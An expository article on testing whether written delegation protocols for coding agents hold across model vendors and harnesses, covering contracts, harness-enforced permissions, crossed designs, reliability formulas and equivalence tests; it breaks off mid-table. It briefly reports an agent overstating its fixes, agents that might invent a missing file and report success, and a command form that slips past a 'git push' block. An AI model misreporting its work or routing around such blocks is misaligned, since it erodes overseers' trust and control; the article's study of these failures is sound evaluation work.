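# Reproducibility across model vendors and agent harnesses: does a delegation protocol hold when the model and the framework change?

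## What a delegation protocol is, and what it means for one to hold

A delegation protocol is a written set of rules for handing work to an AI agent. It specifies the task, the agent's authority, what the agent must report back, and when it must stop and ask. Companies and individual programmers write these rules because agents now do much of their work without anyone watching each step. For example, an agent takes a bug report, changes the code, runs commands, and returns a finished patch.

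People usually test a protocol on one vendor's models inside one piece of software. If the agent seems to behave well there, the reason may be the protocol's rules, the model, the software around it, or a lenient judge of the results. Someone who then switches vendor wants to know whether the good behaviour will continue. Following one job through is the easiest way to introduce the terms needed to discuss that question.

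### One task, from instruction to report

*Software Delegation Contracts* (Schmalbach, 2026) tests coding agents on a small web service of about 600 lines, built for the purpose and planted with faults. One fault is in the email address check, which rejects any address with a plus sign, so a user cannot sign up as pat+newsletter@example.com. None of the existing tests catches this. Suppose someone hands the bug to Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes in detail how this agent works.

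The model reads and writes text, but it cannot open a file on its own. Everything else is the harness, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools, manages what text stays in its view and carries out the actions it requests. Before the bug report, Codex sends the model base instructions, a list of tools (one runs shell commands, another keeps a plan), a description of which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, any standing instructions from the user, and the name of the current directory.

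The model then returns either a final message or a request to use a tool. In this example, it would probably first request to read the validation code. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the text so far and sends all of it back to the model, which may next request an edit to the file and then a test run. This can go on for hundreds of tool calls. It ends when the model returns a message with no tool request. That message is the report that the pattern now accepts plus signs, there is a new test, and everything passes.

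Whether the agent's report is true is a separate matter. An Anthropic engineering article on evaluating agents distinguishes the record of what an agent did and wrote from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. An agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

One attempt of this kind is a run. The specification text is the exact wording of the protocol that the agent receives. A configuration is one model, at one setting, inside one version of one harness. The definition includes the harness version because, as *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) explains, an update to the harness can change the available tools, how it handles context or how the loop ends, while the model stays the same.

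There is a popular formula, "agent = model + harness", and *Harness Engineering* (2026) credits its spread to a series of posts that Trivedy wrote for the software company LangChain in early 2026. It makes the two parts look easier to swap than they are. Codex ships different base instructions for different models, so a user who changes only the model also changes some of the text the model reads. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter stand-in, and a rule from the opening may come through that intact or only in condensed form. Some pairings are also awkward to set up at all. According to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, Claude Code and Codex are closely coupled to their makers' models, whereas products such as Hermes Agent accept any model. (Codex is a partial exception, since Bolin notes that it can talk to any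 server that implements OpenAI's programming interface.)

An agent harness, which some people call a scaffold, is different from an evaluation harness, which runs agents through test tasks and grades them. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) proposes four conditions for an agent harness: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; tools; management of the model's context; and at least one control that works whether or not the model follows its instructions.

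### The contract and its four parts

Schmalbach describes delegated work as a contract with four parts. The task covers the objective, scope, non-goals and success criteria. Authority covers the files the agent may change, the commands it may run and the actions it must not take. The work package is the changed code and the evidence about it that the agent returns. The acceptance context is the setting in which someone decides whether to accept the work, including who reviews it and by what criteria.

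Every delegation has these parts in some form, but they are mostly implicit, scattered across the prompt, the repository's permissions and the code reviewer's habits. Schmalbach's explicit version is a document with six headings: objective, non-goals, authority, expected tests, required evidence and acceptance criteria. He compared it with ordinary prompts in 64 runs. As evidence, the agent must supply a summary, the changed files with a reason for each, the commands it ran, the tests and their results, and the known limitations of the work.

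None of the six headings deals with stopping, so a broader account is useful here. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposed design from Google DeepMind, defines delegation as a sequence of decisions about who does what, together with a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability. The definition also includes clear roles and boundaries, and some means for the parties to trust each other. Much of the framework concerns markets in which agents bid for work and build up reputations, a very different setting from one coding agent with a page of rules. The paper reports no experiments.

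Two of their points carry over. First, an agent may be reluctant to challenge a request, out of sycophancy or a trained habit of following instructions, so a protocol should not depend on it objecting unprompted. Second, the right response to a failure depends on whether the damage can be undone. If a step is reversible, the delegator can hand it to another agent, but a failure in an irreversible and critical task should end the work or bring in a human. A written stopping rule puts some of this into the specification, though crudely.

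Four rules are enough for a running example:

1. Edit only the files on the attached list.
2. Run the test suite before you report.
3. State the known limitations of your work in the report.
4. If a file on the list is missing, stop and ask.

Even these simple rules leave room for interpretation. A proper fix for the email bug includes a new test, but if the list names only the validation code, creating a test file may break rule 1. One model might create the file, while another might leave it out and mention the gap under rule 3, and both readings would be defensible. The rules also differ in how easily an outsider can check them. For rule 1, the outsider can compare the changed files with the list. For rule 2, they can look at the command log, since the agent's own word is not enough. Checking rule 3 takes some judgement. Rule 4 applies only when a file is missing, so to test it an experimenter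 has to remove one on purpose and count only those runs.

### Rules a model reads and rules software enforces

Engineers often use the word protocol in a different sense, to mean a format for messages between programs. The best-known example is A2A, short for Agent2Agent, which Google released in April 2025 to let one agent delegate work to another. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains the current version for developers. An A2A task is always in one of nine states, including working, completed and input required. A client that sends a message to a finished task gets a named error. Programs that follow the specification handle these states and errors in the same way whichever models they use, and A2A is designed for clients that cannot see the other agent's model, tools or plan.

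However, A2A leaves the agent to decide which state to report. If two agents cannot find a file, one may put the task into the input-required state, while the other may invent the file and mark the task completed. Both have exchanged valid messages. Tomašev and colleagues make the related criticism that a client using A2A will accept a completed task without further verification.

Adding more fields has limited benefit. *LDP* (Prakash, 2026) proposes a message format that also carries the model's family and version, a confidence score for each result and a note on whether anyone verified it. Software can require a number in the confidence field but can't make it accurate. In Prakash's small test of 15 tasks, a model combined the answers of three agents, and the combined answers were worse with noisy information of this kind than with none.

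Signed permissions are stricter. Nelson (2026) describes one such scheme in *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, an Internet-Draft, which is a working document of the body that standardises internet protocols. Before the agent starts, the user signs a receipt that lists allowed and denied actions, each as an operation paired with a resource. A verifier checks every action against the list before it runs. Nelson bans natural language from these fields because a phrase like "manage email" does not specify which operations it permits. The receipt can therefore express only what fits into such pairs, and Nelson concedes that a user who allows writing to a calendar may not have meant to allow wiping it. The receipt can also contain a fingerprint of the model. With that option on, the verifier blocks a different model from working under the old signature, so the protocol is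 designed not to hold when the model changes.

Harnesses enforce rules too. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the program enforces permission rules, while instructions in a prompt or in a project's CLAUDE.md file only shape what the model tries to do. To block an action whatever the model decides, Anthropic recommends a hook, a script that runs before the tool call. Enforced rules can still miss commands they were meant to block. For example, a rule that refuses commands beginning with "git push" does not catch "git -C . push", which does the same thing.

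Software can enforce rule 1 of the example fairly well, since a harness can refuse to write to any file off the list. A script can run the tests after the agent has finished, which makes rule 2 unnecessary rather than enforcing it. For rule 3, software can reject a report that lacks a heading for limitations, but the agent can still write "none" under the heading. For rule 4, a script can detect a missing file and halt the run, but it will not help when the file exists but is empty, a case where a sensible agent would probably also ask.

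Enforcement by the harness affects portability because it doesn't carry over when someone moves the protocol's text to another harness. Suppose a protocol says "edit only the files on the attached list," and agents never edit an unlisted file in a harness that blocks such edits. Those runs can't show whether the instruction had any effect. Agents may edit unlisted files when given the same protocol in a harness without the block.

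### Three claims behind "it holds"

The claim that a protocol holds across models and harnesses can be about conduct, cause or benefit. The claim about conduct is that agents follow the rules at a similar rate in every configuration. Its measure is the conformance rate, the share of runs in which the agent does what a given rule requires. The claim about cause is that the specification text produces this conduct in every configuration. Its measure is the text effect, the conformance rate with the text minus the rate without it in the same configuration. The claim about benefit is that the protocol brings the same improvement in every configuration, for instance in faults caught or time saved.

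An example with invented numbers shows how these can differ. Suppose configurations P and Q use different models and different harnesses, and have the following conformance rates for the four rules.

| Rule | P without the text | P with the text | Q without the text | Q with the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Edit only listed files | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 2. Run the tests | 97% | 98% | 40% | 98% |
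| 3. Report known limitations | 40% | 90% | 10% | 60% |
| 4. Stop and ask if a file is missing | 5% | 85% | 5% | 85% |

With the text, agents run the tests in 98% of runs in both configurations, so the claim about conduct is true. The claim about cause fails in P, where the text raises the rate by only one percentage point, compared with 58 in Q. Agents in P nearly always run the tests without the text too, perhaps because P's harness already includes that instruction.

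For known limitations, the pattern is reversed. The text adds 50 points in each configuration, but agents conform in 90% of runs in P and only 60% in Q. If one stated limitation in ten leads a reviewer to a real fault they would otherwise have missed, the 50 extra statements per hundred runs lead to five extra faults found in each configuration. The benefit is then the same in both, despite the different rates of conformity. This result depends on what the agents write. If agents in Q mostly write filler about how further testing may be useful, the benefit there falls to almost nothing, with no change to the figures in the table.

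Rule 4 passes on both conduct and cause because the rates match and the text adds 80 points in each configuration. But if P is an interactive session with a programmer who answers within a minute, and Q runs overnight with nobody there, an agent in Q that stops at midnight has nothing to deliver in the morning. Stopping may still be better than inventing the missing file, but the benefit is not the same as in P.

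The flat row for rule 1 is plausible, because in Schmalbach's 64 runs no agent changed a file outside the expected set, with or without a contract. The claim about cause is false in both configurations because there is almost nothing for the text to improve. The list could still help a reviewer check quickly whether the patch strayed, which would save about as much time in P as in Q even if the agents' behavior doesn't change.

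How close two rates must be to count as similar is a judgment that should depend on the rule. A five-point difference may not matter for a rule that requires a section on limitations, but may matter a great deal for one about edits to a payment system. The evidence needed also depends on the claim. Runs with the text in several configurations are enough to compare conduct. Testing whether the text caused that conduct also requires runs without it in each configuration. Showing that the text is beneficial requires a measure independent of the rules, such as minutes of review or faults that reach users.

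A team that only wants to change vendors without unpleasant surprises needs only the claim about conduct, because it hardly matters to them why the agents run the tests. Someone who recommends a protocol to other teams is usually also claiming that the protocol causes the conduct. Those teams have little to gain from adopting its wording if their agents would have behaved the same way without it.

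## Measurement theory: separating the text from the model and the harness

### A crossed design with a no-text arm

Suppose a rule requires an agent to run the test suite before it reports, and configurations X and Y both conform in 95% of runs when they receive the text. Without the text, X still conforms in 90% of runs, but Y conforms in only 20%. The text effect is 5 percentage points for X and 75 for Y.

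These figures don't show where the difference comes from, because X and Y differ in both model and harness. X's model may have learned to run the tests in training, or X's harness may include an instruction to run them. To separate these explanations, an experimenter needs a crossed design, in which every model runs in every harness, with and without the text. With two models and two harnesses, that makes eight groups of runs. Invented results might look like this, with X in the top row and Y in the bottom row.

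| Model | Harness | Without the text | With the text | Text effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 95% | 5 points |
| 1 | 2 | 25% | 95% | 70 points |
| 2 | 1 | 88% | 95% | 7 points |
| 2 | 2 | 20% | 95% | 75 points |

Without the text, model 1 mostly stops running the tests when moved to harness 2, and model 2 mostly starts running them when moved to harness 1. The difference comes from the harness, so the next step is to read its built-in instructions. If model 1 had stayed near 90% in harness 2, the model would have been the more likely cause.

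Experimenters run crossed designs, but mostly to study how well agents perform. *MedicalHarness* (2026) reports 8,025 runs in which each of five models worked in each of five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times per task. On average, the model accounted for 58% of the variation in outcomes, the harness for 12% and run-to-run chance for 18%. The other 12% was interaction, meaning that some pairings did better or worse than the separate effects of the model and the harness would predict. These shares concern success at medical tasks and don't measure what a page of delegation rules adds. In *Skill Roulette*, Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026) plan a study closer to that question, with four harnesses, two models and several versions of the written instructions.

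Some cells of a crossed design may carry no information, because the harness makes the decision that the rule is about. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found an extreme case in their own benchmark, where agents collect trade records from an unreliable mock service. The harness retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. When the researchers left those decisions to the models and also scored the submitted records against the true ones, eight models' scores ranged from 0.974 to zero. Neither change was enough on its own. The gap between 5 and 75 points also arises partly because X could improve by at most ten points. The text removed half of the misses in X (from 10% of runs to 5%) and fifteen-sixteenths of them in Y (from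 80% to 5%), so the effects still differ, but by less than the point gains suggest. Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, found limits in both directions in the records of SkillsBench, a benchmark that runs coding agents with and without "skills", which are files of instructions for a type of task. They compared 1,531 pairings of a configuration with a task. In 921 of these the agent never succeeded without the skill, so the skill couldn't lower the success rate, and in 210 it always succeeded, so the skill couldn't raise it. A protocol study should include some rules that agents follow about half the time unprompted.

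### What the no-text arm should contain

The no-text arm keeps the task and drops the protocol, but this can also remove information needed to pass the grader. One SkillsBench task asks for a distance computed from earthquake data, and the grader accepts only answers within 0.01 km of its own. The skill names the map projection that produces this answer, but the task prompt does not. Agents scored 71.2% with the skill and 3.8% without it, and much of that gap may come from the skill disclosing the projection. Zhang and Long found three such tasks and confirmed two by running the grader. Excluding all three lowers the average gain from 17.6 to 15.3 points.

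A delegation protocol can easily produce the same artefact. Suppose the text requires a heading called "Known limitations" and the checking script searches for that heading. An agent without the text may describe the limitations well in its closing paragraph and still fail, because the script would be measuring whether the agent knew the heading's name. The checker has to accept any reasonable statement of limitations in both arms, so a human or a model probably has to read the reports without knowing which arm they came from.

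The no-text arm is never empty either, because the harness adds its own text. When Lee and colleagues sent a trivial prompt to the model Sonnet 5.5, the first request came to about 19,400 tokens (word fragments) in Claude Code and 2,300 in a lighter harness called Pi. Zhang and Long report that in four of six "no-skill" runs for which the maintainers had extracted the prompt, the harness OpenHands still listed 48 skills of its own. The text effect is therefore always measured on top of what a particular harness already supplies, and a low figure may mean that the harness already includes similar text.

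Testing a rule that no agent would follow by accident avoids part of this problem. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) used a project file to tell Claude Code to begin every new or changed function with the comment "@tracked". Without the file, none of 524 functions had the comment. With it, 67.7% did. Because the baseline is zero, the conformance rate equals the text effect. However, adding a pointless comment has little in common with stopping to ask about a missing file, which requires an agent to give up on finishing the job.

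*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) kept realistic rules and sorted them by whether they oppose what agents do unprompted, determined partly by rerunning tasks with the rule withheld. All 12 models scored lower on rules that oppose the default than on all rules together, by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points. This is good evidence that plain conformance rates overstate how well agents follow rules, and do so about twice as much for some models as for others. The sorting doesn't replace a no-text arm, though, because it gives each rule one label for all models, while in the invented table the default depends on the configuration.

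### Controls for length, wording and meaning

A page of rules may change an agent's conduct simply because it is long, formal and full of headings. An irrelevant text of equal length controls for this. Huang (2026), in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, tested model-written instructions for data-science work on 56 tasks, using nine model settings from three vendors. The control was guidance on office supplies, in the same format and within 1% of the same length. Agents passed 67.5% of tasks with the real instructions, 66.9% with the office-supply guidance and 68.3% with neither. These differences are within the noise. The office-supply result gives little support to the explanation that the content helped but the extra length cancelled the benefit, which Huang could not have checked by testing only the real instructions.

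A with-and-without comparison can also credit the wrong part of a text that does help. İşcan (2026), in *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?*, studied an instruction that told a model to treat its code as a scientific conjecture and try to refute it, in the spirit of the philosopher Karl Popper. Given eight attempts per problem, a very small model solved 34.8% of problems without the instruction and 56.7% with it. It also solved 56.7% with the section headings alone, and about 54% with general programming advice of the same length. Popper's method apparently had little to do with the 22 points. (On a much stronger model all four versions landed between 95% and 97%, so there was no room to see anything.)

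The choice of irrelevant text is a matter of judgement. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026), a paper on worked examples in prompts, recommends random text as a standard control. Huang avoided random strings because they might distract a model in an unrealistic way. İşcan's general programming advice is a stricter comparison because it could be useful in its own right. For a delegation protocol, a page of rules about brand colours under the same headings would probably work, though unrelated instructions can change behaviour too.

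The reworded version instead tests whether a rule's success depends on its phrasing. If the rule fails in another phrasing that means the same, a user who edits the protocol may lose the effect. Keeping the meaning fixed is difficult. In *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026), the researchers listed the essential content of each document, generated the rewrites from that list, and then audited them for omissions and additions. Even small additions can have a large effect. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), information about a low level of financial enforcement reduced compliance with a rule in half of the models, and Kimi's compliance fell from 93% to 40%. Adding a stated penalty therefore makes a different rule for measurement, even though an author might think of it as emphasis.

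Reversing a rule is the most direct way to check that an agent acts on what the text means. Suppose one version of the protocol requires the report to list limitations before the changed files, and a second, otherwise identical version requires the opposite order. If agents swap the order when the text does, they are following the text. This works only if the rule is arbitrary. If "run the tests" is reversed to "do not run the tests", an agent that ignores the change may be following its training or the harness's own instructions. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) uses instructions that conflict with training, such as writing code without comments, so it instead measures whether a model can override its training.

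Researchers don't always run the reversal test, even when they recognise its value. *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?* (2026) describes a small model that answered both situations correctly in 98.7% of test pairs, where the two situations in a pair differed by one condition. The model's developers still decline to call this rule-following, because they had not yet run what they consider the decisive experiment, which would keep the situation fixed and change only the rule so that the right answer changes. İşcan wrote an inverted version of the Popper instruction that told the model to look for confirmation, but didn't use it at scale in the tests of whether the code worked.

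A stopping rule needs one more control, because an agent that stops and asks in every run will conform perfectly whenever a file is missing. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) includes a version of each scenario that has no rule and in which circumstances permit the action the rule would have forbidden. For the missing-file rule, the equivalent control is a set of runs with all the files in place. If agents ask in 85% of runs with a file missing and 80% of runs with nothing missing, the protocol has mostly produced agents that ask regardless.

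All this multiplies the number of runs. Three models, two harnesses and five arms (the text, no text, irrelevant text, rewording and reversal) make 30 groups, and 60 runs in each come to 1,800 for a single task. That is affordable for small coding jobs. In a pilot by Lee and colleagues, the median session cost between 5 and 15 cents, depending on the configuration, which would put the total at about $100 to $300. Longer tasks cost more, and a study usually needs more than one task.

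### Generalizability theory

Each configuration has its own text effect, so results from several configurations need a summary. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026), a study of rules in simulated populations, divides a rule's average effect by its spread across configurations. In the invented table, the average effect is 39 points and the standard deviation is also about 39, which suggests that the average describes none of the four cases. But the ratio doesn't show where the spread comes from, which here is almost entirely the harness.

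Generalizability theory separates the sources of variation in scores. It comes from educational testing, where a student's mark depends on the examiner and the question as well as on the student. A harsh examiner lowers everyone's marks without changing the ranking, but an examiner who favors long essays moves some students up and others down, which can change who comes first. Researchers use the theory to estimate how much of the variation each source contributes (its variance component), and then to calculate how reliable a ranking would be with a given number of examiners and questions.

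Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, apply this to leaderboards for agents, with models in the place of students and harnesses in the place of examiners. For a benchmark with *t* tasks and *h* harnesses, the reliability of the ranking of models is

V / (V + VT/t + VH/h + E/(t × h))

Here V is the variance between models that persists across tasks and harnesses. VT is the model-by-task variance, which is large when different models are good at different tasks. VH is the model-by-harness variance, and E is the remaining variance, including chance. The formula leaves out harness effects that are equal for all models, because they don't change how the models rank. The result lies between 0 and 1 and equals the squared correlation between the models' benchmark scores and the average scores they would get across all comparable tasks and harnesses.

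Adding more tasks can't make up for having too few harnesses. As *t* grows, VT/t and E/(t × h) shrink towards zero, but VH/h stays the same because it doesn't contain *t*. Reliability therefore can't exceed V / (V + VH/h). If V and VH are equal, this limit is 0.5 with one harness and 0.67 with two, however many tasks are run.

The paper also defines inter-scaffold reliability, which measures how similarly the same models rank on the same tasks under two different harnesses, much as inter-rater reliability measures agreement between two examiners. As the number of tasks grows, it approaches V / (V + VH).

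Hardy and colleagues analyzed 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks. Their main results concern the nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard; the other 13 come from the Harbor Index. Rankings of fixed pairings of model and harness are very reliable, between 0.935 and 0.994, but reliability falls to between 0.148 and 0.841 when models are ranked regardless of harness. Inter-scaffold reliability ranges from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. Even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by no more than about 0.10, and on Online-Mind2Web only from 0.148 to 0.153.

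The individual figures are less certain than the proof. Each of the nine benchmarks has only two or three harnesses, and on some benchmarks hardly any model ran in more than one. For the programming contest benchmark USACO, the data cover 13 models, two harnesses and 14 pairings, so exactly one model ran in both. The 95% interval around the 0.151 for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577. The scores also measure task success, so they don't show whether a harness that changes which model solves the most problems also changes which model follows a stopping rule.

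Repeating the same run many times helps even less than adding tasks. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, gives a simulated example in which language models rate short texts. Five repeats with one model and one prompt agree with each other at about 0.93, but the reliability of a single rating is 0.74 when other acceptable models and prompts are considered. Five repeats raise that reliability to 0.78, while four ratings spread over two models and two prompts raise it to 0.88.

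### Ranking versions of a specification

A team with several drafts of a protocol may want to know which one produces the highest conformance rate across models and harnesses in general. The formula above can be turned round for this purpose, with drafts in the place of models. This is an adaptation and does not appear in Hardy and colleagues' paper. With many tasks, so that the task terms vanish, the reliability of the ranking is

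S / (S + SM/m + SH/h)

S is the variance between the texts' average rates. SM is the text-by-model variance, which is large if one text works better with Claude and another with GPT. SH is the text-by-harness variance, and *m* and *h* are the numbers of models and harnesses in the test. The no-text arm can be included as one of the texts, which also guards against ranking several texts that are all useless.

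Suppose S is 1, SM is 0.6 and SH is 0.3. With one model and one harness, reliability is 1/1.9, or 0.53.

| Models | Harnesses | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.74 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.77 |

If the effects follow a normal distribution, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen drafts is the better one about 76% of the time at a reliability of 0.53 and 83% at 0.74. The improvement is worth having, but a six-configuration test can't be relied on to pick the better of two drafts of similar quality.

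The calculation omits a three-way term for drafts that suit a particular model only inside a particular harness. This term could be substantial, because some harnesses closely fit their makers' models. Including it would add its variance, divided by *m* × *h*, to the denominator. If that variance were 0.4, the figure would drop to 0.43 for one configuration and 0.71 for six. All of these inputs are invented, and real ones would have to come from a crossed experiment with several drafts.

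The formula also assumes that the *m* models are independent draws from the population of models that the team cares about. Three models from one vendor share training data and methods, so if one misreads a phrase, the others are likely to misread it too. One way to handle this is to split SM into a vendor part and an individual model part, say 0.45 and 0.15. Using three models from three vendors divides both parts by three, which gives the same 0.74 as before. Using three models from one vendor divides only the 0.15, and reliability with two harnesses is 0.61.

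Models from one vendor can still differ a lot. In McMillan's experiment, the comment appeared in 67.7% of functions with Sonnet 4.6 and 54.9% with Opus 4.6, both from Anthropic and both run in the same version of Claude Code. Opus 4.7 reached 82.0%, but it needed a newer version of the harness with different default settings, so McMillan does not attribute the difference to the model. Testing a single vendor's models can't show how much of the variation comes from the vendor. Hardy and colleagues count the same model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models, which is reasonable for ranking systems but would inflate *m* here. Separate vendors aren't fully independent, since the same rules were largely the hard ones to follow across the 12 models in Harness-IF, which come from ten companies.

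A team that will only use two named configurations can ignore most of this. Kishore distinguishes between random and fixed models. Models are random when they are a sample from a wider population, and disagreement between them then counts as error. If the models tested are the only ones that matter, they are fixed, and their disagreement is part of what the team wants to measure. Reliability is higher for this narrower claim (0.98 instead of 0.93 in the simulated example), but the higher figure applies only to those models and no longer holds once the vendor replaces one of them.

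### How many runs, and when two rates count as the same

Lee and colleagues admit a task to their study only if the agent does the right thing in all 60 of 60 runs. If the true success rate were 0.95, the chance of this would be 0.95^60, or 4.6%. Sixty clean runs therefore put the lower 95% confidence bound on the rate just above 0.95. Ten clean runs put the bound at only 0.74, and a bound of 0.99 requires 299 clean runs. With one miss in 60 runs, the bound is about 0.92.

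The calculation requires independent runs collected after the protocol is final, and people often neglect these conditions. If a team rewrites the protocol until it gets sixty clean runs, the result is partly luck, and the team needs sixty new runs, which Lee and colleagues plan to collect. McMillan found no comments in 524 baseline functions and derives an upper limit of 0.73% by treating them as 524 independent trials, but the functions come from 50 sessions. Finding none in 50 sessions only rules out a rate above about 6% of sessions containing the comment. The difference hardly matters for that experiment, since the rate with the file was 67.7%, but it would matter in a study of a rare violation.

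A whole job can also have a low success rate even when each step has a high one. Lee and colleagues give the example of four steps that each succeed with probability 0.6, where all four succeed in 13% of runs. If four rules are each followed in 95% of runs, all four are followed in 81%. These figures assume that failures are independent. If the same few runs break every rule, nearly 95% of runs could still follow all four, so a study should report the share of runs that follow every rule as well as the rate for each.

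Estimating a text effect takes more runs than estimating a single rate because the effect is a difference between two rates. With 60 runs per arm, Y's effect of 75 points has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so the effect is clear. X's effect of 5 points has a margin of about 9, so the data can't distinguish it from zero. Detecting it reliably would take roughly 430 runs per arm. With ten runs per arm, as in some of Lee and colleagues' planned comparisons, two rates must differ by at least 40 points for the difference to be statistically significant.

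A finding of "no significant difference" does not show that a protocol holds across configurations. Suppose 90% of 60 runs conform to the protocol under one configuration and 85% of 60 runs conform under another. The difference isn't significant, but its 95% interval runs from about −7 to +17 points, so conformance under the second configuration could be as much as 17 points lower.

In an equivalence test, the experimenter sets a margin, the largest difference that would not matter, and claims equivalence only if the whole confidence interval for the difference, usually a 90% interval, lies inside it. With a margin of 10 points, the study with 60 runs does not show equivalence, because its interval extends to 15. With 600 runs per configuration and the same two rates, the interval is about 2 to 8 points, so the configurations are equivalent by this standard. The difference is also statistically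 significant, but a difference can be real and still too small to matter. The experimenter has to choose the margin for each rule before seeing the data.

Showing that two text effects are equivalent takes more runs, because it involves four rates. In the earlier example, the text raised the rate of reporting known limitations by 50 points in both P and Q. To have a good chance of showing that these effects are within 10 points of each other, one would need around 570 runs in each of the four groups.

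Zhang and Long's reanalysis shows how a null result can mislead. In the SkillsBench records, 13 tasks had lower scores with the skill than without it, but none of the losses was statistically significant. Each task had at most three runs with the skill and three without, so the tests could detect only losses above about 24 to 30 points. When the researchers selected pairings that seemed to show harm and checked them on held-out runs, the average loss was still 6.9 points.

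McMillan's study distinguishes more carefully between evidence of no effect and a failure to detect one. Neither the length of the project file nor a contradictory instruction in a second file had a detectable effect on how often the comment appeared, and a Bayesian analysis favoured no effect by about ten to one for length and nearly twenty to one for the contradiction. The position of the rule and the number of files also had no detectable effect, but the analysis gave no such support for these two. McMillan can rule out effects above about six points for them, but not smaller ones.

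## Experiments on delegation itself

Few experiments have varied how work is handed to an agent and measured what the agent then did. Most used one vendor's models inside one product. The main exception is a set of 1,200 runs that used models from two vendors, each in its own vendor's product.

### What a written contract adds

Schmalbach compared ordinary requests with explicit contracts for the same ten tasks on his small web service. The tasks cover five kinds of work: repairing failing tests, fixing validation bugs, writing missing tests, tidying code and updating documentation. The ordinary requests read like messages from a competent colleague, with natural hints about scope, and contain the same facts about the task as the contracts. This makes the comparison fair, and it also makes any advantage of the contracts hard to show.

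Two Claude models did the work in Claude Code: Sonnet 4.6 and the weaker Haiku 4.5. Sonnet attempted each task twice with each kind of instruction and Haiku once, which gives 30 matched pairs. Four more runs used the contract plus a fixed report template. Scripts checked the results with tests that the agents never saw. Where the task was to write tests, a script planted a fault in the code and checked that the agent's new tests caught it. Three Claude reviewers then scored each patch and report without knowing which instruction the agent had received. (An AI assistant from the same model family had also built the tasks and run the agents.)

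All 64 runs passed the hidden checks, so the contract made no difference to correctness, but it did change the reports. The reviewers' mean score for sufficient evidence rose from 3.90 to 4.73 out of 5, with 22 of the 30 pairs improving and none getting worse. The share of reports listing the changed files with reasons rose from 7% to 93%, the share listing the commands run from 7% to 70%, and the share stating known limitations from 0% to 80%.

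That last figure is a text effect of 80 points for rule 3 of the running example. The effect may be somewhat inflated, because Schmalbach's summary describes the figure as a count of known-limitations sections, and an agent that mentioned a limitation in passing may not have been counted. The figure also means that a fifth of the agents left out something the contract explicitly required. With the template, all four reports contained every required section, but with only four runs, the lower 95% bound on that success rate is 47%.

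The contract also raised the average length of the reports from 769 to 1,661 characters, and the study has no control with irrelevant text of the same length. Reviewers may have rewarded length and tidy headings. Their notes suggest this isn't the whole explanation, since the reviewers credited specific items such as test counts before and after the change.

Agents with a contract used 13% more tokens and took 38% longer. Their patches were 45% larger, mostly because of extra tests, and in four pairs reviewers marked this down as doing more than the task required. On one tidying task, the contract made the work harder to judge because it required that a piece of logic "exist exactly once", which left reviewers unsure how much the shared function should do.

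The contract helped Haiku, the weaker model, more than Sonnet. Haiku's evidence score rose by 1.00 and Sonnet's by 0.75, while the reviewers' rating of ambiguity fell by 0.50 for Haiku and 0.10 for Sonnet. Schmalbach attributes this to the stronger model already writing better reports unprompted, which leaves the contract less to add. This is plausible, but the scale's maximum of 5 would produce some of the same pattern by itself. The average with a contract was already 4.73, so a model that starts lower has more room to gain. With only ten Haiku pairs, the difference in evidence scores could also be chance.

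### The ceiling on correctness

Every run with the ordinary request succeeded, so a contract couldn't have raised the success rate. It could have lowered the rate, but all 34 contract runs also succeeded, which is modest evidence that a contract doesn't do much harm. These runs don't show whether a contract would help on a task that agents sometimes get wrong.

The same problem affects the rules about authority. No agent strayed outside the expected files in the 30 runs with an ordinary request, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 9.5%. Every agent in both arms also received a standard preamble telling it to work only in its own copy of the code, make no commits, install nothing and stay off the network, so even the arm without a contract had several of the rules a contract would normally include.

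The ceiling also limits what the study can show about benefit, because better evidence is useful mainly for spotting bad patches, and there were none. The reviewers accepted 86% of the work outright when there was no contract and 93% when there was one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In one run without a contract, the agent reported that it had fixed four failing login tests when only two had been failing. Two of the three reviewers noticed the error, but the patch was correct. Schmalbach concludes that the next study needs tasks on which agents fail or drift when given only an ordinary request.

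Longer tasks can also keep scores from bunching near the maximum. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) presents DELEGATE-52, a benchmark in which a model edits a real document and then reverses the edit. One task is to split an organisation's ledger into a file for each expense category and then merge the files back in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so a program can score the result by comparing its content with the original's. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot. Ten round trips make 20 interactions, each in a fresh session.

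The benchmark covers 52 kinds of professional document and 19 models from six vendors. The strongest three scored as follows.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 20 interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 |
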